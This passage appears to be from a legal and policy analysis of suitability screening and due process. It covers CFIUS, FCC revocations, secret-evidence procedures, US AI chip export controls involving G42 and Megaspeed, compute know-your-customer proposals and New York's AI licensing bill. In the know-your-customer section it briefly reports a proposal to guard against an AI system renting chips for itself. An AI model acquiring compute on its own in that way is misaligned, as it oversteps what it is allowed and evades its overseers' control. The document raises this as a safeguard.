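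Ralls won its appeal to the D.C. Circuit in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). According to Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, no federal court had previously considered how due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, applied to CFIUS. The court said it could not review the President's judgment of the threat, but it could decide whether he had followed a fair procedure. It held that the government must tell a company in Ralls's position what action it is taking, show it the unclassified evidence and let it try to rebut that evidence. The court had already given the same rights to organisations that the State Department proposed to label as terrorist, in one case to protect a small bank account. As in those cases, the government could keep the classified evidence secret.

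The government argued that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the President might undo the deal, and could have asked for clearance first. The court answered that Ralls had full property rights under Oregon law once the purchase closed, and that the government could not avoid its constitutional duties by announcing in advance that it might take property away. This reasoning helps owners more than new applicants, because a company seeking its first licence has no comparable property to lose. Nevada limited court review of refusals for the same reason.

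The appeal court sent the case back to a lower court with instructions that Ralls should get the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. It did not know whether a response would change the President's mind, but held that the government could not deny Ralls that chance by assuming a response would be useless. The President could still reach the same conclusion. The right to see unclassified evidence also helps a company much less if the important evidence is classified, because the company may then receive very little.

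### China Telecom's lost authorisation

China Telecom (Americas) could read most of the case against it, but could do little about the main objection, that the Chinese government ultimately owned it. The company provided telephone and internet services in the United States under authorisations from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the authorisations. China Telecom replied with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits, and later filed another 62 pages. The FCC revoked them in November 2021 without holding a live hearing.

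The FCC gave two reasons. The first was that the Chinese government could control the company, which was technically able to monitor, disrupt or misroute American communications. The second was the company's conduct. In 2007 it had promised to take all practicable measures to protect American records and to notify the FBI and two government departments of any application to the FCC. The records were still accessible from China in March 2021, and the company had failed to report two applications.

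The government withheld evidence gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs surveillance for national security. The FCC (2021) said this evidence supported its findings but was "not necessary" to them. A lower court ruled that China Telecom had no right to see it, but that ruling was later vacated as moot.

In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit relied only on the unclassified evidence and upheld the FCC's revocation. It held that either of the FCC's reasons would have been enough. China Telecom called the danger speculative, but the court said the FCC did not have to wait for it to materialise. The company also wanted access to more evidence and a live hearing before a neutral adjudicator. The court thought a hearing would add little because the case did not depend on whether witnesses were truthful.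 China Telecom disputed only the conclusions the FCC had drawn, not who owned the company or what its network could do.

The judges read the classified file to check whether anything in it might help China Telecom, and found nothing. This is a real but limited safeguard, because a judge can recognise a document that clears the company but may not realise that a suspicious message has an innocent explanation that only the company could supply.

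China Telecom appeared to accept that it could not "conceivably come into compliance", because the objection reflected a change in American policy towards China. Caesars could satisfy New Jersey by removing the Perlman brothers, but China Telecom, as a subsidiary, could not change the Chinese state's ownership of its parent company.

The FCC has also acted against other carriers with Chinese owners. It refused China Mobile an authorisation in 2019 for similar reasons, as the D.C. Circuit (2023) recounted. In the Ninth Circuit's *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), two judges upheld the revocation of China Unicom's authorisation and one dissented. The FCC had found that the company failed to dispel concerns about its ownership, so China Unicom bore much the same burden as a casino applicant in New Jersey.

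### Telling the applicant the gist

Officials can give an applicant a summary of the secret evidence, called a gist, which states what they suspect without revealing how they know. Its value depends on how specific it is. An applicant can do very little with a statement that it has "links to organised crime", but may be able to answer an allegation about a particular shareholder and a particular gang.

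A Lithuanian case about a data centre shows how much information a court may consider sufficient. According to the case record on Lexploria, two companies, Ambercore DC and Arcus Novus, began planning Lithuania's largest data storage facility around 2012, to hold information for the state and for businesses such as banks. In August 2016 a government commission decided that the companies did not meet national security requirements. Lithuania's highest administrative court agreed, finding that Arcus Novus had links with Russia's Federal Security Service that endangered the country, as reported in the Lithuania Tribune's *Data center developer Arcus Novus poses threat to national security*.

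The companies complained that they had not had a fair trial, but the European Court of Human Rights (2023) ruled against them in *Case of UAB Ambercore DC and UAB Arcus Novus v. Lithuania*. It noted that the commission had given explicit reasons, so the companies should have known from the start why they had been refused. During the court proceedings they had also received unclassified material, including information from law-enforcement agencies and a six-page report from the state security service. Judge Derenčinović (2023) agreed with the result but called it a "borderline case".

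The European Court of Human Rights decided a second Lithuanian case that day, *Case of UAB Braitin v. Lithuania* (2023), about a company that wanted to buy a property-management business. The court emphasised that the refusal rested only partly on classified information, which did not appear to have been decisive. A government that refused an applicant entirely on secret evidence, as the Licensing Court did with Krasnov, would probably have a harder time defending its decision in Strasbourg.

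### Special advocates

In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the closed evidence and represents the interests of the party that is not allowed to see it. The special advocate can argue for disclosing more of the material and can challenge the rest in a closed hearing. But after reading the evidence, the special advocate generally cannot discuss it with that party, and so cannot ask whether there is an innocent explanation. French's alternative, showing the evidence to the applicant's own lawyers, has the same drawback, although those lawyers will already know the client's business.

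The British government can ask for a closed procedure of this kind when a company challenges a decision under the National Security and Investment Act, as ION Analytics explained. The first such challenge to reach judgment came from LetterOne, an investment group that had bought a small fibre broadband provider. The government made LetterOne sell the provider because sanctioned Russians ultimately owned the group, according to the law firm Ashurst's *First UK National Security and Investment Act judicial review sets high bar*.

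In *LetterOne v SSBEIS* (2024), the government relied in the High Court on open evidence and on closed evidence that it did not disclose to LetterOne or its lawyers. LetterOne lost. *Stringent UK company and data protection laws are no defence*, by the law firm Travers Smith, says that the judge reached his decision on the open evidence and found further support in the closed evidence, which he discussed in a separate closed judgment. LetterOne therefore cannot read part of the court's reasoning. Travers Smith expects this procedure to become routine in challenges to ownership decisions.

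Special advocates cannot make up for the narrow scope of judicial review. Companies can challenge these decisions only by judicial review, and the courts give ministers wide discretion in assessing the security risk (Covington, *Five takeaways from the first court challenge to a UK NSIA final*, 2025). An advocate who persuades the judge that the secret evidence is weak may still lose if a reasonable minister could have acted on it.

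### Reasons and time limits

An applicant needs written reasons to decide whether a challenge is worthwhile. China Telecom received a long public order that set out the FCC's findings about its ownership, network and broken promises. Krasnov learned only that his licence would be against the public interest, so he had no findings to correct.

Time limits protect applicants from waiting indefinitely, but they can also make it harder to respond or go to court. When Ralls brought its case, CFIUS had 30 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation, and the President then had 15 days to decide. A temporary CFIUS order could therefore last at most 90 days, which was too short for the courts to hear a case and its appeals. The government argued that Ralls's challenge to the CFIUS order was moot because the President had replaced the order. The appeal court let the challenge proceed because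 Ralls could face another short-lived order.

The FCC's decisions took much longer. Judging by its file number, China Mobile's application dates from September 2011, more than seven years before the FCC refused it. China Telecom had about a year and a half between the agencies' recommendation and the revocation, but had to stop its services by January 2022, almost a year before the appeal court ruled. A longer investigation gives an applicant more time to answer the regulator, but does not allow it to keep operating during an appeal.

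### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The case for secrecy is strongest when disclosure would identify an informant. If the law required full disclosure, the police would often keep their information to themselves, and the regulator might license someone the police knew to be a front for a gang. Intelligence agencies face a similar choice, since a company that learns what they intercepted may also learn how to avoid interception. American judges have also said that they are poorly placed to assess threats to national security, and that officials must often act on informed judgement instead of firm proof.

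The main argument against secrecy is that hidden evidence is more likely to be wrong. An informant may be mistaken or have a grudge, and an agency may confuse two people with similar names. The person accused is often best placed to notice the error. In *Ralls*, the court quoted a 1959 Supreme Court ruling that the government must disclose its evidence so that the individual "has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to hide weak evidence, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The British government must report on its use of closed procedures, but the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* counts applications, declarations and judgments, which give little indication of whether the secret evidence was reliable.

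In several of these cases the government could have made its case without secret evidence. The courts thought the open evidence was enough against China Telecom and LetterOne, and that the secret evidence did not appear decisive in *Braitin*. This suggests officials should have to show that they cannot make their case openly before they rely on secret evidence. Such a rule would not remove all unfairness, because an official who has read a damaging secret file may find the open evidence more convincing than it is.

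A ban on secret evidence would also be easier to follow in cases about foreign ownership than in cases about crime. A government can usually prove from public records who owns a state-controlled company, but a hidden link to a gang may be known only to an informant. The ban would therefore do the most harm in the cases where the applicant also most needs to answer the evidence.

### Australian rulings in 2025 and 2026

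Australia's highest court has since accepted tighter secrecy than French described in 2009. In 2022 it upheld a law that let judges rely on information known to the government's lawyers but hidden from the other side. The judges split four to three, Hume (2022) reported in *SDCV v Director-General of Security*. The majority held that no fixed minimum of procedural fairness applies to every case, and that the test is whether the law causes "practical injustice", according to CommBar Matters' *No “minimum requirement” of procedural fairness applicable to all court proceedings*.

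The next challenge came from a telecommunications company known as MJZP. In June 2021 Australia's domestic intelligence agency gave the home affairs minister an adverse security assessment of the company, according to the High Court of Australia's case page for *MJZP v. Director-General of Security & Anor*. MJZP asked a tribunal to review the assessment, and the minister certified that disclosing certain documents and evidence would be against the public interest.

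If such a case went from the tribunal to the Federal Court, the law required that court to do everything necessary to keep certified material from anyone but the judges hearing the case. MJZP argued that this restricted procedural fairness more than reasonably necessary, according to Banco's *High Court uphold validity of s46 of the Administrative Appeals Act* (2025). All seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected the argument in August 2025 in *MJZP v Director-General of Security* (2025). The wording of this law gives courts much less room than the South Australian law does to let a company's lawyers read the evidence in confidence.

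MJZP then tried to obtain material about the minister's decisions to issue the certificates. Justice Perry of the Federal Court of Australia refused the request in *MJZP v Director-General of Security* in June 2026. She found a real risk that disclosure would harm the public interest, and thought the information was unlikely to help the company much. Five years after the adverse assessment, MJZP still could not see the certified evidence or the material behind the decision to keep it secret.

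## Screening the operators of large compute: G42 and US chip export licences

Whereas Lithuania could stop two companies from building a data centre on its own territory, the United States can influence who runs large data centres in other countries, because it controls exports of the chips they need for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls and issues the licences.

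Screening cluster operators is practical because training a frontier model takes many chips or a long time. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in New York's law, in about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days, and 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years. Few companies can buy or rent 100,000 chips, and those that do cannot easily hide it from their suppliers.

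Faster chips would reduce the size of the cluster needed, and a developer could split the work between several sites. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one, so checking clusters is a better way to find the companies that train frontier models than the people who use them.

### G42 and its links to China

G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres, cloud services and AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials worried mainly about the company's links to China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42, alleging that it had ties to the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei and to companies that worked with China's military.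 If he was right, American chips in Abu Dhabi might have helped companies that could not legally buy them.

In 2024, G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. That April, Microsoft agreed to buy a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and take a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement that gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI.

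Caesars had kept its Atlantic City casino by removing two people, and G42 likewise got rid of the assets that worried US officials. An outsider can check fairly easily that a company has sold its shareholdings and replaced its equipment, but it is much harder to check whether the company still shares technology with its former partners. Microsoft's seat on G42's board could help, since a director sees more of a company than a foreign official does. But Microsoft stood to profit from G42's growth, so it was a less independent supervisor than the special manager at Crown.

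In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as the H100. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, a single cluster of 35,000 would reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

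### G42's position in late 2026

In July 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its export controls on the UAE, so G42, its cloud division Core42 and several American companies operating there can, for now, receive AI chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported the department's reasons, which were that the UAE had long worked with the United States against Iran, had helped during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, and was a major trading partner and investor. These are reasons to trust the UAE as an ally, but they provide little information about G42's customers or security.

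The exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 become American companies or BIS renews its approval. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), the companies would have to seek renewal through BIS's advisory opinion process. The rule does not define an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists possibilities including incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or placing the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. Export-control experts told the outlet that they had never seen such a clause and did not know whether to take it seriously. Bloomberg had reported in September that G42 was holding exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

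Britain's Gambling Commission promised to give applicants specific examples of any concern, but G42 has to guess whether a new address would be enough or whether Abu Dhabi must give up control. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, expected Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's status without restructuring the company.

The July rule also committed the government to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Donald Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. The payment does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment, but a business connection to the president's family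 will make it harder for outsiders to trust the result of a suitability test, which is supposed to examine such connections.

### Validated end users and the diffusion rule

The United States briefly had a more systematic way to vet data-centre operators. Under its validated end-user programme, the government vets a buyer once, and suppliers can then ship approved goods to it without a separate licence for each sale. The Commerce Department extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. An operator that applied had to provide information about:

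- its ownership and corporate structure
- its current and prospective customers
- the physical security of its sites
- its cyber security, including who could gain access to its systems
- its procedures for complying with export controls

It also had to keep records, report to the department and accept on-site reviews by American officials. A committee drawn from several departments decided on applications. Approval required a unanimous vote, but a majority vote could remove an operator later.

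This was close to a full suitability test for an operator. It covered the operator's customers as well as its owners, and it continued after approval, much as casino and bank supervision does. An operator that did not want to apply could still receive chips if its supplier obtained an ordinary licence.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader framework, the AI diffusion rule. The rule gave close allies easy access to chips, capped the amount most other countries could buy, and kept tight restrictions on countries under American arms embargoes. Trusted data-centre operators could qualify for exemptions from some of these limits. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models.

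The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rescission removed the country groups, the control on model weights and the validated end-user status for data centres. The general validated end-user programme remains. Export law can still apply to models without the weights control, and the government applied it to Anthropic's models in 2026.

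Commerce abolished the published test for data-centre operators four months after exempting G42 by name. The test was demanding, but a rival operator could read it and try to qualify, whereas G42's exemption depends heavily on relations between two governments.

### The rules in force since November 2026

The rule that replaced the diffusion framework took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that this remote access could support weapons development and cyber attacks.

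A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary based elsewhere is also covered if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries.

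"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores nearly 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule affects many customers that could not train a frontier model as New York defines it. The rule makes more sense as a control on Chinese use of American chips in general, including to run models.

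Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that suppliers must obtain information on how a data centre vets its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not provide it, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The Dutch Bibob Act treats an applicant's refusal to answer questions similarly, but under the export rules a supplier can break the law because its customer withheld information.

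The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre already has. If the operator later starts renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The rule excludes systems that only recommend products or posts, although Katten noted that the rule's introduction seems to contradict its text on this point.

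A Chinese company has a better chance of renting the most advanced chips than of buying them. BIS reviews applications involving large rentals case by case, but presumes it will refuse direct sales to companies based in restricted countries, with a limited exception for less powerful chips going to China or Macau.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion to someone other than the approved user. US-based companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. For the UAE, suppliers need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). G42 still has that approval, but it probably does not allow G42 to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company, because the control on renting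 to restricted countries applies worldwide.

BIS may not have the power to regulate rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not covered, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend the law to remote access. The bill has passed the House, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

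BIS now also maintains that some rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) criticises this as a retroactive prohibition. The bureau's position complicates suitability screening, which relies on an applicant's record of obeying the law. An operator that followed the bureau's advice when it rented chips to a Chinese company could now look like an offender.

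### Megaspeed: the allegations and the findings

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to press reports summarised in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Renting chips to Alibaba is different from smuggling them into China, which would involve moving the hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

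The smuggling claims come mostly from the press. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* recounts an October 2025 investigation that alleged Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. It also cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia had supposedly stopped selling to the group. Nvidia argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship.

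American officials also suspected Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder and a former executive, of links to Chinese intelligence. Officials disagreed about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China's government rejected the claim. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 because of scrutiny of his relationship with her, but the board reinstated him 11 days later.

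The government gave its own account that month in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed but said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

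On 23 November 2026 the US government moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by American export controls. BIS will presume that it should refuse licence applications for these companies. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the government's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were involved, or would become involved, in diverting advanced computing equipment. The End-User Review Committee, whose members represent several departments, made the decision.

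The listing is a finding about risk and does not establish that Megaspeed has diverted any chips. It resembles a finding of serious danger under the Bibob Act, but Dutch authorities have to justify their suspicion, whereas the American notice did not identify the products or the intended recipients. Alibaba, which owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, another listed company, called the listing "erroneous" and denied that Apex had diverted restricted chips.

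Megaspeed's listing came about two years after the investigation began, and a faster decision might have contained the risk. Nvidia's private ban came much sooner, but its effect is doubtful if the reports of later shipments are right. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted for months to see the company listed.

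Commentators also disagree about what the listing will achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, objected that it lacked a designation that extends American controls to more foreign-made goods, which the department had used against other companies. He thought the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware replied in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing matters because it replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of refusal.

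US government departments also disagree about which companies are acceptable buyers. Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 272,000 older AI chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2025. Nvidia said the licences came with strict conditions. Even so, an operator in Malaysia might reasonably object to turning away a tenant that the US government had approved as a buyer.

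### Checking the tenants

In 2023 American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting their most advanced chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed rules modelled on banks' checks on their customers. Compute providers would verify the identity of customers that used more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report any customers that matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The government could also require providers to refuse some customers.

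The threshold would be the total number of operations, which providers can estimate from their bills because they charge by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour). At the rate assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, equivalent to using 100,000 chips for a month or 10,000 for most of a year. The November 2026 rule instead measures a customer's capacity, so a customer can exceed its threshold by briefly renting 1,000 chips, while one with 500 chips stays below it however long it uses them. Total operations would be the better measure for finding the developers of frontier models.

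Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services. They argued that a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and can switch it off, whereas the United States cannot take back a chip after exporting it. A ban might also push Chinese companies towards their own hardware. This is a good argument for treating rentals more leniently than sales, as the United States now does, but it assumes that the provider is trustworthy. A provider secretly working with a customer will neither report the customer nor cut off its access, so checks on customers do not remove the need to vet operators.

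Customers could evade the checks by splitting their work between providers, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate to prevent this. The proposal left open whether developers that own their hardware, and so have no provider to check them, should monitor their own use and keep similar records. It focused on training and left large-scale use of finished models for later. In a footnote, Egan and Heim suggested that providers verify that every customer is a genuine legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent chips for itself.

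The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 that would have made some of these checks compulsory. American cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. The draft relied on executive orders issued by Trump in January 2021 and President Joe Biden in October 2023. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

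The November 2026 rule uses export controls to revive part of the 2024 draft. Suppliers are asked to check how foreign data centres vet their customers, but the rule does not create the general identification system that the draft proposed for American cloud providers.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Six US senators from both parties introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S.4456, in April. The bill would require a licence for every export of covered AI chips to a company that is based in a "country of concern", such as China or Russia, or has its ultimate parent there. It would ban such exports of the most powerful chips, cancel existing licences and suspend new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

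For the chips that remained available, the government would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved a licence. It would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. Officials can hardly certify what a company will do in future, so this wording might stop sales in practice. The government would also have to explain how the licence conditions would deal with laws that require companies to help their country's security services.

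The bill treats American operators more generously. A "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to its own data centres abroad without a licence, except in Macau, Hong Kong and countries under arms embargoes. The Commerce Department would write the detailed test after a public consultation, but it would have to include:

- standards for physical and cyber security, remote access, and the repair and disposal of chips
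- a limit of 10 per cent on the combined beneficial ownership of entities based mainly in countries of concern
- strong know-your-customer checks
- a requirement to keep at least half of the company's covered computing power in the United States
- a preference for chips that support American manufacturing

An annual audit or attestation would cover compliance with all but the last of these. The ownership limit is easier to apply than a vague test of foreign influence, although an investor with a small stake can still have influence through a contract or a loan. The manufacturing preference has nothing to do with whether an operator is trustworthy. Only companies that wanted the exemption would have to meet the standards, so the bill would not create a general licence for cloud providers.

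G42 could not use the exemption because it is a foreign company, although the bill asks the department to consider extending the exemption to some allied countries. BillTrack50's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) recorded no action on the bill after senators referred it to the banking committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

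### Appeals against export decisions

An applicant for an export licence usually gets a chance to respond before BIS refuses. The bureau sends notice that it intends to deny the licence, explaining as much as it thinks national security allows, and the applicant has 20 days to answer. If BIS still refuses, the applicant can appeal within 45 days to the under secretary of commerce. The under secretary can reconsider the merits but also runs the bureau that made the decision, whereas British gambling appeals go to an independent tribunal.

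The licence applicant is often the American seller, although the dispute may be about the foreign operator. The operator can supply evidence and may be able to appeal if the decision directly harms it, but much depends on how hard the seller is willing to argue. A seller with many other customers may prefer to drop the sale.

A company on the Entity List has to ask the End-User Review Committee to remove it, so Megaspeed would have to persuade the same committee that listed it. The committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. If the committee refuses, the company cannot use the ordinary appeal to the under secretary.

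Companies have little recourse in court because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, tried the second argument in 2022, and a federal appeal court thought it unlikely to succeed. An operator that challenged the November 2026 rule might have a stronger case, because BIS had said that renting out computing power was not covered. The constitutional argument that helped Ralls would be harder to use, because Ralls already owned US property, whereas a foreign operator may only be hoping to buy chips.

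G42's best remedy is probably diplomacy. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and hosts American military bases, so its government can press G42's case before the April deadline. Megaspeed cannot expect similar help from Malaysia, where its subsidiary Speedmatrix is based. Malaysia's government has said it will tell data centres there not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies.

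## Laws and bills on who may develop frontier AI

Export licences influence who can run large clusters abroad, but they do not stop American companies from training frontier models at home. New York's legislators have written two schemes for those companies. A 2025 bill would let an official refuse a licence because of the applicant's character, much as a casino regulator can. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to name their main owners.

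### The character test in bill A3356

New York State Assembly Bill A3356, the *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025), would require a licence for "high-risk" AI systems. New York's secretary of state, whose department already licenses occupations such as barbers and estate agents, would decide who gets one. The bill has been in the Assembly's science and technology committee since January 2025 and will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the 2025–26 session ends.

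Under section 513, the secretary can refuse an applicant unless its "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" both "command the confidence of the community" and justify the belief that it will do business honestly, fairly and efficiently. The secretary can also refuse because of "any person associated with the applicant".

Most of this wording comes from New York's Banking Law, under which the regulator assesses the "financial responsibility, experience, character, and general fitness" of lenders and cheque-cashing businesses. A3356 replaces financial responsibility with ethics, so section 513 does not test whether a developer can pay for the safeguards it promises. The bill also shifts the burden of proof, because an AI company would get a licence unless the secretary found it unfit, whereas the banking regulator must first find a lender fit. In this respect A3356 is more favourable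 to applicants than New Jersey's casino law.

The test suits AI less well than cheque cashing. Customers hand a cheque casher their money, so they mainly need to know whether it is honest. An AI developer's honesty matters too, especially when it reports on its own safety tests, but "the confidence of the community" could also cover how people feel about the technology. An official could use the phrase against a company whose products threaten local jobs, even if nobody doubted its integrity. The bill's ethical code might help to define "ethics", but it gives little guidance on judging a chief executive because it mostly describes how AI systems should behave, for example by respecting people's autonomy and privacy.

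A3356 also does not define "associated" or list which links count, so a developer would not know whether the secretary could hold a minority investor, a cloud provider or a large customer against it. The Dutch Bibob Act does list the relevant links, and Dutch courts still spent years interpreting that list.

An application has to be in writing and under oath. Section 513 requires:

- the applicant's name and address, with the names of its members if it is a partnership, or the date and place of incorporation if it is a company
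- the names and the home and business addresses of its principals, its officers and the members of its ethics and risk management board
- every known general use of the system, including uses the applicant foresees adding later

This is very little evidence of anyone's character, far less than New Jersey demands from casino applicants. The secretary could ask for more, because the bill lets the secretary decide the form of the application and requires rules making applicants disclose "all material owners and interest holders". The secretary could also question people under oath and demand documents and source code. Anyone who knowingly made a false statement of a material fact in an application would face a fine of up to $500, six months in prison or both.

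A 16-member council would advise on whether to grant each licence. Its members would be the secretary, 11 other state officials, such as the attorney general and the superintendent of state police, and four people from the AI industry. The industry members could end up advising on a competitor's character. The bill bars anyone with control over an approval from having an interest in the application, but this rule may not apply to council members because their advice is not binding.

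### Who would need a licence

A3356 covers software that performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence and that could cause significant harm to people, infrastructure or the environment. It has no threshold for computing power. Its examples include systems that store patient records, guide vehicles, score people's credit or profile them for advertising. Frontier models would probably qualify, but so would the software of many hospitals, lenders and advertisers. A state office that had to investigate all of these organizations would have little time to examine each one closely.

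Training a frontier model would usually not require a licence. Except for autonomous weapons, section 511 requires a licence to operate a high-risk system that is "presently performing functions for its intended purpose". A developer could therefore finish training before the secretary had examined its owners. Internal use might trigger the requirement earlier, because the wording is not limited to products on sale. Even then, the requirement would apply too late to address Smith's worry that a new model could be stolen from a poorly secured cluster.

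When software's source code is public, the bill treats the website that hosts the code as the operator, so the secretary would assess the fitness of the website's owners instead of the people who wrote the software. A developer would also commit a crime by deliberately or negligently letting high-risk source code spread beyond control without the secretary's written permission. Both rules concern source code, although a frontier model's value and danger come mainly from its weights.

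The secretary would periodically review licensees' source code. Licensees would need the secretary's approval to add a feature or change how a system makes decisions. They would also need a supplemental licence, on the same terms as the first, for each further high-risk system, which would let the secretary reconsider their fitness each time.

### Suspension, revocation and appeal

Section 515 lets the secretary revoke or suspend a licence if the company breaks any provision of the article, fails to file reports, ignores a demand or knowingly connects its system to an uncertified one. The secretary can also do so because of any fact that would clearly have justified refusing the licence. A company could therefore lose its licence because of an unsuitable new owner, although the bill does not require the secretary's approval before someone buys a stake.

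The secretary could also suspend a licence for up to 30 days without notice or a hearing, either for "good cause" or because of a substantial risk of public harm or of code spreading beyond control. Section 502 weakens the protection of the 30-day limit by adding a separate emergency power. A suspension under that section lasts until proceedings to revoke the licence are over. The department must start and decide those proceedings promptly, but has no fixed deadline.

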